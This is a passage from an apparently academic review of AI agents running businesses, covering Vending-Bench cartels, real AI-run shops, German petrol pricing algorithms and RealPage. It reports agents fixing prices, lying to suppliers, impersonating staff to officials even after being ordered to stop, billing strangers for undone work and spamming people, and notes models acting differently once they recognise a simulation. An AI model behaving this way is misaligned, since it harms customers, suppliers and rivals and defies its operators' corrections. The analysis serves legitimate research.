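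Most conditions were run only three times in Agent Bazaar, five times in Magentic Marketplace and ten times in *Diagon*. The five firms in a market are not independent observations, because one firm's price cut affects all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's record of no bankruptcies among 15 firms therefore rests on only three markets. Even if each market had a 63% chance of at least one bankruptcy, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three runs.

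## Simulated and real firms run by language models

In the pricing games, an agent made one or two decisions per period and the researchers fixed everything else about the firm. An agent that runs a whole business also chooses products, bargains with suppliers, answers complaints and decides what to write to rivals. It can make money in some ways that its operator would not accept, and a model of price competition leaves out most of these.

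### A vending machine judged on its final balance

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year, starting with $500. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and collects the cash. It can also keep notes and set reminders. Sales depend on the agent's prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

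Andon Labs added these difficulties after running real machines. Backlund and Petersson (2025) had found that performance varied widely in the simpler original version, *Vending-Bench*. The new version also states the goal more clearly: the agent should maximise profits and its bank balance, and will be "judged solely on" that balance at the end of the year.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, according to TechFeed, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

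Press reports have mixed up the scores from the two versions. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 as a single firm, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes that figure to a year of competition, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports it as a result of the competitive game. In Arena, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol and well ahead of Kimi K3, which had about $3,200.

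| Model | Balance as a single firm | Balance in Arena | Rivals in Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |

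Every model in the table made less money in Arena than alone, but the difference does not measure the effect of competition. The last three models together finished with $26,554 in Arena, far more than any of them made alone. Competing sellers cannot earn more in total than a well-run monopolist with the same customers and the same space for stock, so the Arena market must be larger than the solo one.

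The averages also come from only five or six runs per model. Andon Labs reports a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between their single-firm scores means little. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its figures from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

### Price agreements and invented quotes

The next table shows how successive models treated rivals and suppliers. It draws on three Andon Labs posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6 and the July round, it also uses Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* and coverage by Inc. Russia.

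| Model | Price agreements in Arena | False claims to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted proposals from others | None found |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted one | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Initiated every cartel in its five games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | None found |
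| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected them about 30 times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Yes |

Opus 4.6's cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. The agent also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

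Matching a one-cent price cut is a very weak punishment. Suppose three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, and everyone buys from the cheapest. A firm that cuts its price to $2.14 triples its sales, so for each bottle it used to sell, it earns $1.92 on the first day instead of 65 cents. If its rivals then match the cut and the price stays at $2.14, it earns one cent a day less per bottle than it did at $2.15, and the first day's gain takes 127 days to cancel. A price war down to $1.50 would cancel it in two days.

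Opus 5 became a wholesaler, offered rivals discounts only if they kept their retail prices at the level it chose, and threatened a price war if they refused. This is a stronger method because a supplier can punish a price cut by withholding the discount, without lowering its own price. Fable 5 had earlier planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

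Over the whole July round, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts do not show which model was least reliable, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. They are also a poor measure of harm to customers, because customers pay less when a cartel breaks down.

It is unclear whether price-fixing benefited the agents. Fable 5 finished last in its Arena round, behind Opus 4.8 and behind GPT-5.5, which had refused every proposal. This fits the earlier two-firm market, where a firm earns more by undercutting a rival that charges the cartel price than by charging that price too.

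In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same tendency to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The number of emails does not fully explain its cartels, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

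Andon Labs counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, because models often misremember prices. In one such case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

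Real suppliers might be harder to fool, because a buyer can invent a price as easily as a seller can invent an award. They could ask for an invoice or raise their list prices to leave room for discounts. If simulated suppliers do not adapt in this way, lying will be more profitable in the benchmark than in a real market with repeated dealings.

### Misalignment or a badly stated goal

The operator in Vending-Bench 2 is a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff. If the company wants only what its instructions state, the agents that lied were aligned with it. Their instructions were to maximise a bank balance, and saving 35 cents on every soda increases that balance. The harm falls on suppliers, rivals and customers, whose interests the instructions do not mention. BusinessDay reports a broader instruction for Opus 4.6, to do "whatever it takes", which an agent could read as permission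 to cheat.

But few real owners who ask for the highest profit want fraud or an illegal cartel. They don't state these limits because they expect an employee to know them, and law and custom normally fill this gap in a contract. Fable 5 evidently knew the limits, since it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". This behaviour was misaligned with what such an owner would want.

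Comparing models supports the second reading. GPT-6 Astra pursued the same goal without lying, and it has the highest single-firm balance on the leaderboard, $15,515. Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion, although it still lied to suppliers. The instruction therefore allows misconduct but does not make it inevitable, and a model can score highly without it. A direct test would be to repeat the games with an added instruction to deal honestly and obey competition law. If the lies and cartels disappeared, operators could largely solve the problem by writing better instructions.

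The year-end deadline creates another difference between the stated goal and what an owner wants. Suppose a $3 refund keeps a customer who brings in $1 of profit a month. An owner who plans to stay in business for years should pay it. An agent judged on its balance at the end of December loses money on any refund it pays after September. Opus 5 ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. If this became more common late in the year, the deadline would be a likely cause. If it was just as common early in the year, the agents may have undervalued customers, or the simulated customers may have kept buying however the agents treated them.

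### Agents that know they are in a simulation

The models also identified their customers as simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". On this view, an agent that forms a cartel in Arena is like a person bluffing at poker, and its behaviour is not evidence of how it would run a real shop.

According to Inc. Russia, the researchers at Andon Labs acknowledged that the models knew about the simulation, and said that the benchmark offers individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. But Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that the results can't be dismissed, because people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has yet shown that current models do.

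This reply is a good reason for caution, but an operator cannot infer from it how often an agent would lie in a real business. An agent that knows it is in a simulation may behave worse because nobody gets hurt, or better because it expects researchers to read its emails. This knowledge could also distort comparisons between models. If Opus 5.5 recognised the test more often than Opus 5 did, its refusal to collude might reflect that recognition rather than a greater respect for the law.

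Fable 5's refusals are also hard to interpret. It lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect rather than the most harmful conduct, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

A more realistic test would start from the records of a real business. Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the operating histories of real cafés, shops and radio stations can become repeatable evaluations. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* calls these copies of real businesses "digital clones". An agent that takes over halfway through a real history should have fewer clues that its situation is artificial.

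### Several agents inside one firm

A single agent ran each simulated vending business, but a larger firm would probably divide its work among several. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared the two arrangements on 12 tasks. The organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones.

A simple calculation shows one way this could happen even if all the agents are identical. Suppose an organisation asks five agents for a business plan and adopts the one with the highest apparent profit. Each agent produces an unethical plan 20% of the time. An ethical plan earns 10. An unethical plan appears to earn 15 but later costs the organisation 20 in fines and lost customers. The organisation will choose an unethical plan whenever at least one of the five is unethical, which happens 67% of the time.

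| | Chance of an unethical plan | Average apparent profit | Average gain to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20% | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Best of five plans | 67% | 13.4 | −0.1 |
| Best of five, after a review | 23% | 11.1 | 6.6 |

In the last row, a reviewer removes three-quarters of the unethical plans before the organisation chooses. This returns the operator's gain almost to what one agent would have achieved, so the operator has paid for five agents and a reviewer without any benefit. It would do better to subtract the expected cost of fines and lost customers from each plan's profit before choosing, if it could estimate that cost.

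Ethical considerations can also get lost as work passes between agents, even if no agent intends or detects the loss. If a warning about a product has to pass through four agents, and each leaves out one in ten of the warnings it receives, only 66% of warnings reach the end.

Economic models usually treat a firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. Reorganising the firm in such a model changes how well it finds profitable actions but not its goal. The model therefore cannot represent a firm whose agents behave acceptably individually but not together. To capture this, a modeller has to specify who proposes actions, who chooses among them and what information each passes on. Twelve tasks are too few to establish how large the effect would be in firms organised differently.

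### Real shops and cafés

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt to let a language model run a real business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero. Anthropic considered the shop close to a success, though it failed in some curious ways.

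By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Customers could request products on Slack, and Andon Labs staff charged a fee for physical work such as restocking. The machines took more than $14,000 in sales but made no meaningful profit, because the agents put pleasing customers first.

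In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* tested a kiosk with two agents, one to run it and one to act as chief executive. Futurism reports that, even with the second agent in charge, the business lost its initial $1,000 after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office had since improved. He said that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. But his company runs the machine, and a fair test would compare it with a similar machine managed by a human.

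A café is harder to run. Andon Labs opened one in Stockholm, where an agent based on Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café's agent, Mona, wrote to the alcohol licensing department in an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same in another employee's name.

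Mona's emails went to real officials, so misconduct also happens outside simulations. Mona repeated it after an explicit order to stop, which is difficult to blame on a badly stated goal. Still, the café is not an ordinary business. Andon Labs says it set up the café to discover how AI agents fail and formally employs all the staff, so no worker's livelihood depends on Mona alone.

### New businesses and their losses

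AI agents have done worse at starting businesses from nothing than at running an office vending machine, which comes with a location and regular customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. All 15 businesses on the benchmark's list lost money, and together they made 12 sales.

| Developer of the model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss |
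|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $256 |

SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), which consists of AI-generated summaries, reports that each business had $1,000 in starting capital and that the trial lasted 77 hours. OpenAI's agents lost the least although they sold nothing. An agent that spent no money would have beaten all 15, so a ranking by profit can reward inactivity. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days, so such a short trial is weak evidence of whether these businesses could have become profitable.

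A similar experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages.

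Access to the models cost about $2,800, almost eight times the roughly $360 that the agents spent on purchases and other transactions. Most economic models of the firm leave out this cost of deciding what to do. One model, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting may have been its most profitable option if the operator counted the cost of running it, since every step cost money and no revenue was in sight.

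The cost of running a model could also affect the choice between models that succeed. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the operator paid these fees out of its final balance, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

### Agents that are too generous

The agents running the office machines earned no meaningful profit and gave up money that their operator could have earned. This contradicts the usual model of the firm, as the cartels and invented quotes do, but in the opposite direction. Buyers may welcome it, but the agent is still misaligned if its operator wants a profit.

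Suppose a can of soda costs an office kiosk $1, and the kiosk sells 60 − 20p cans a week at a price of p dollars. A profit-maximising agent would charge $2, sell 20 cans and make a weekly profit of $20. An agent that wants to please customers might charge $1, sell 40 cans and make no profit. The customers' gain, which is what the cans are worth to them minus what they pay, would then rise from $10 to $40.

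The combined gain of the operator and customers is $30 at the higher price and $40 at the lower one, so efficiency is again a poor guide to how well an agent serves its operator. A researcher who assumed that the agent maximises profit would also get the kiosk's costs wrong when estimating them from the agent's price, because with this demand a profit-maximising firm charges $1 only if each can costs it minus $1.

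In a market with rivals, generosity lowers every operator's profit, just as the agent that overvalued each sale did. A generous agent would also be an unreliable cartel member if customers could talk it into a discount. Customers who discover this have a reason to keep asking, so the operator's losses may grow over time.

The early office agents were generous to people they dealt with directly, while many of the 2026 models were ruthless towards simulated suppliers and rivals. Newer models may be more ruthless in general, and few published results compare the same model in both settings to test this. But the same agent could also treat different parties differently. Opus 5 lied to suppliers but never directly to customers. A modeller could allow for this by giving the agent's objective a separate weight for each group it deals with. The kiosk agent charges $2 if it puts no weight on customers'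 gains, and $1 if it weights them equally with profit. An operator could estimate such weights by giving copies of an agent the same decision and changing only who bears the cost.

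## Algorithms and AI agents observed in real markets

Andon Labs' shops had real customers, but researchers set up the shops to study them. Data from ordinary markets can cover thousands of firms whose owners chose their software to make money. But outside observers cannot control these markets. An economist studying petrol prices, for example, cannot make a station cut its price, and often doesn't know which stations use pricing software.

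### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change to a public database within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to measure how margins changed after AI-based pricing software reached the German market in 2017. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software.

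Stations keep their pricing technology secret, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021, working paper) had to infer which of 16,027 stations had adopted pricing algorithms between 2016 and 2018. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week for a break and kept the week with the sharpest one. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

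This rule identified 3,323 adopters, and more than half of their breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017. Among stations with a break in the relevant measure, price changes rose from an average of six a day to nine, and response time fell from 64 minutes to 54.

Even before 2017, the stations that adopted were in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations, so a simple comparison of margins, which showed almost no effect, could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's headquarters may subsidise or support new software for reasons unrelated to any one station. If margins rise more at stations whose brands adopted widely, the software is a plausible cause.

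By this method's estimate, adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. Margins rose by 0.9 cents at stations with competitors in their postcode and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents at stations without any. The highest prices at stations without competitors fell.

The main comparison covers nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations. Where one station adopted, the average margin in the market did not change significantly. Where both did, it rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, but most of the increase came after more than a year:

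| Time since both stations adopted | Rise in margin (cents per litre) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 7–12 months | 1.2 | about 0 to 2.4 |
| More than 12 months | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as evidence that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete. If they had simply been bad at competing, margins should have been high from the start and fallen as the algorithms improved.

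Where both stations had adopted, a station was also 18 percentage points more likely to answer a rival's price cut with its own cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Fast responses make undercutting less attractive. In the linear two-firm market, a firm that cuts its price from 6 to 5 gains 4 per period until its rival matches the cut, and then loses 1 per period for as long as both charge 5. If the rival takes an hour to respond, the losses cancel the gain after another four hours. If it takes five minutes, they do so after another 20 minutes.

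The published article measures adoption differently. According to Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, it no longer uses the size of price changes and adds how strongly a station responds to crude oil prices and local weather. About a fifth of stations still count as adopters. Margins rise by about 15% overall and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations that have all adopted. The announcement of a later talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives the last figure as 30%.

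### Objections to the petrol result

The estimate for two-station markets is imprecise. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of these markets, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in margins is 0.8 to 5.6 cents. In the 2021 version, the estimates for stations with and without competitors differ by 0.6 cents, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the difference could be due to chance.

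A more basic objection is that nobody observed the software. A trade magazine reported that the Danish company a2i Systems had offered its pricing software in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software. Even if the stations did adopt it, the software might not be able to learn a cartel strategy. The published description of a2i's algorithm mentions no experimentation with prices, and the algorithm does not explicitly model competitors' behaviour. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that agents that learn only from rivals' past behaviour and maximise current profit cannot reach collusive equilibria.

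A brand's headquarters could have made other changes in 2017, such as taking pricing decisions away from station managers. This would cause breaks at many of the brand's stations and might raise margins without any learning software. Assad and colleagues tried a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, which headquarters does not decide. It gave similar but somewhat larger effects for individual stations. The broadband data were not detailed enough to use for the two-station markets, which provide the most important result.

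The evidence on matched price cuts has a similar weakness. The researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded to rivals, so their quick responses are unsurprising. But this cannot explain why adopters followed cuts and not increases, and the researchers still found the effect on margins when they identified adopters without using response times. A shared fall in wholesale costs could also make two stations cut prices within minutes of each other, though shared cost increases should then have produced matching price rises.

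Even with these objections, there is a fairly strong case that something in 2017 raised margins where competing stations changed their pricing together, but a weaker case that algorithms learned to collude.

### Higher prices from different pricing speeds

Software can raise prices even if it never learns to punish a rival. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers. An appendix by Brown and MacKay (2021) lists seven brands of allergy medicine, with more than 1.5 million price observations from a single retailer. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but some did so more often than others, and the faster firms appeared to follow automated rules based on rivals' prices.

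Suppose that in the linear two-firm market, one firm sets its price once a week and the other once an hour. The slow firm knows that its rival will respond almost immediately and that it can't change its own price again until the next week. If the fast firm always chooses its best reply, 3 plus a quarter of the slow firm's price, it raises its price whenever the slow firm does. The slow firm therefore loses fewer customers from a price increase than it would if both firms set prices at the same time, so it charges 4.29 instead of 4.

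The fast firm can do better by choosing a rule that is not its best reply. If it always charges 0.80 less than the slow firm, the gap stays the same when the slow firm cuts its price. The slow firm therefore cannot win customers by cutting its price, and it charges 5.60.

| Fast firm's rule | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both set prices at once) | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
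| Best reply | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Charge 0.80 less than the rival | 5.60 | 4.80 | 31.36 | 38.40 |
| Match the rival | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

A promise always to undercut raises both prices here, even though it sounds like fierce competition. This happens only if the fast firm sticks to its rule. Once the slow firm has set a price of 5.60, the fast firm could earn 38.72 that week by breaking the rule and charging 4.40. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains that software lets retailers commit to a rule in the short run. The best-reply rule needs no such commitment, since the difference in speed is enough to raise prices.

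The first version, Brown and MacKay (2019), showed that simple linear rules like these can raise prices. The published article adds that they can create lasting price differences between retailers and make mergers more harmful to buyers. The retailers' observed behaviour fits the model's assumptions, but this does not establish how much of their prices the mechanism explains, because that would require knowing what they would have charged with equal technology.

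MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treats this as a distinct form of harm because it needs no collusion. In the best-reply case, each firm maximises its own profit, and a regulator would find no agreement or punishment to forbid. The matching rule is harder to classify. It produces the cartel price and makes any price cut unprofitable, so it would count as enforcement in the audit of language-model agents, even though the firms never made an agreement.

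Assad and colleagues considered whether differences in pricing speed could explain the German petrol margins. If so, margins should rise when only one of two competing stations adopts a pricing algorithm, but they found no significant rise at stations whose rival had adopted one. They concluded that the speed model does not seem to apply to German petrol, although it may fit the drug retailers well.

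Another petrol market provides better evidence for commitment. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies an antitrust settlement after which one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. The settlement was meant to protect competition but weakened it, and margins rose. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them, so its own price becomes a commitment, like that of the slow firm in the example.

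This appears to contradict Keppo and colleagues' experiment, in which language models charged less when only one of them could see the other's past prices. Both results can be right if the starting points differ. In the linear market, a firm that can no longer observe its rival and becomes a price leader charges 4.29, which is above the competitive price but well below the cartel price.

### One adviser for many landlords

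RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents. Renters and public authorities accused landlords of using it to coordinate rents, drawing on confidential data that competing landlords supplied. In this account, the landlords' algorithms did not have to learn about each other, because RealPage already held information from many landlords.

Whether a shared adviser raises prices depends on its objective, what it knows and whether its clients follow its advice. If both firms in the linear market ask the same adviser for their individually best price, it should tell both to charge 4, whereas an adviser that maximises their joint profit should tell both to charge 6. Either firm could then earn more by charging 4.50 while the other charged 6, but an adviser that sees its clients' actual prices would notice.

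The renters' main federal case ended in settlements totalling $359.9 million, according to the law firms that represented them (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval in October 2026 (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cautioned that the approval was "not the final word necessarily" in litigation over algorithmic pricing.

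The US Justice Department sued RealPage separately in North Carolina, where a judge approved their settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using non-public information to help landlords set rents. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, the state of North Carolina was continuing its own case. Other authorities have settled with individual landlords. The District of Columbia, for example, agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two of them (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

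Settlements are poor evidence of how much the software raised rents, if it did, because defendants also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The cases show which facts lawyers consider important, above all the exchange of non-public data. But an adviser that wanted to raise rents could recommend high prices to all its clients using only public data, so banning the use of confidential data does not fully address the problem of a shared objective.

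Shared agents can also lower the prices bidders pay in auctions. Assad and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti, which found that advertisers paid less when they bid through common intermediaries, at the platform's expense. In the earlier auction of two computing slots, firms with values of 10 and 8 might use the same bidding agent. If the agent withholds the lower bid, the winner pays nothing instead of 8.

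The German petrol stations may also have used the same pricing software. Nobody outside the industry knows how many competing stations bought from the same company, so the rise in margins could reflect a common vendor, separate algorithms that learned to accommodate each other, or both. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. For language models, the census would also need to record whether the provider pools its customers' data, because two shops that use the same model may have similar pricing tendencies without having access to each other's information.

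### Language models that trade for real people

There is much less evidence on language-model agents that trade for real people. The clearest examples are two experiments Anthropic ran with its own staff and Claude models. No large independent field study seems to exist yet.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person.

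Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold* describes four versions of a market that Anthropic ran for the same 69 people. Only one version led to real exchanges. Every agent used the large model Opus 4.5 in two versions, while some used the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the other two. Opus agents made more deals and got better prices, but the people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they had done worse.

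An operator can replace a bad agent only after recognising that it performs poorly, and a person who sells a snowboard once cannot see the price a better agent would have obtained. Competition may therefore fail to remove bad agents. The experiment does not show that better agents create more value overall, because the seller's gain from a higher price is the buyer's loss.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

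Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Most models of delegation assume that the operator's preferences are clear and focus on whether the agent will serve them. These agents had no apparent conflict of interest, but they acted on inaccurate information about what their operators wanted. A mechanism that rewards honest reports would not fix this, because an agent can be honest and still be wrong about its operator's preferences.

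Anthropic also repeated each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its bargaining results more than its instructions did. In the simulated marketplaces, too, changing the model sometimes changed the outcome completely. But in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, a small change in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Instructions may matter more when an agent has to decide which goal to pursue than when it is only haggling for the best deal.

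Neither experiment included firms that repeatedly set prices for the same customers, so neither can show whether agents would form cartels in a real market. The participants worked at the company that built the agents, and the stakes were low. Agents that run businesses, such as the shop in Project Vend, are more like real firms, but few exist, and they have rarely competed with other AI-run firms. Evidence about shopping agents still comes mainly from simulations such as Magentic Marketplace, which cannot show how real sellers would adapt to these agents.

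### Comparing the field with the laboratory

The German study and the pricing experiments both indicate that prices can rise when algorithms face each other, and that rivals may respond to price cuts, but the size of the increase differs. Two patient language models in Keppo and colleagues' experiment had margins 70% above the Nash level, compared with an increase of about 38% in Germany. When a patient model faced a myopic one, the margin was 32% above the Nash level. In German markets with one adopter, the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 10%. A human station manager may respond differently from a myopic language model.

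The delay in Germany also matches the simulations only loosely. Assad and colleagues point out that profits in Calvano and colleagues' simulations barely changed for the first 500,000 periods, or almost five years at five minutes per period, while German margins rose after about one year. The software may have trained in advance or learned faster than Q-learning, or the delay may have had a cause other than learning, such as station owners taking a year to trust the software with higher prices.

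Researchers cannot place the German margins on the outcome index used in simulations, because they do not know the Nash price or the cartel price. A 38% rise from the Nash margin would give a price index of 0.76 in the linear market but only 0.40 in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Both figures assume that German stations charged the Nash price before 2017, which they may not have done.

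Costs and sales are partly hidden as well. Assad and colleagues knew regional wholesale prices but not what each station paid for petrol or how much it sold. They could therefore measure margins per litre but not profits, and could not test whether a station lost money by undercutting its rival. They also measured whether a rival responded to a price cut but not by how much, so they could not distinguish punishment from an ordinary best reply.

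Observers usually cannot see the agents' instructions, and different instructions can produce identical prices. In the linear market, prices of 4.29 and 4.07 arise when a slow firm competes with a fast one that always chooses its best reply. They also arise when one operator tells its agent to treat each sale as costing 0.54, which is a case of strategic delegation. Prices alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but the cases call for different remedies. Making both firms set prices at the same time would bring prices back to 4 in the first case and change nothing in the second.

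Access to the software would settle some of these questions. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag those that punish price cuts. A regulator can examine the code of a pricing rule but not the intentions of a human manager. This helps less with a language model, because nobody wrote down its pricing rule and a regulator would have to infer it from the prices the model sets in tests.
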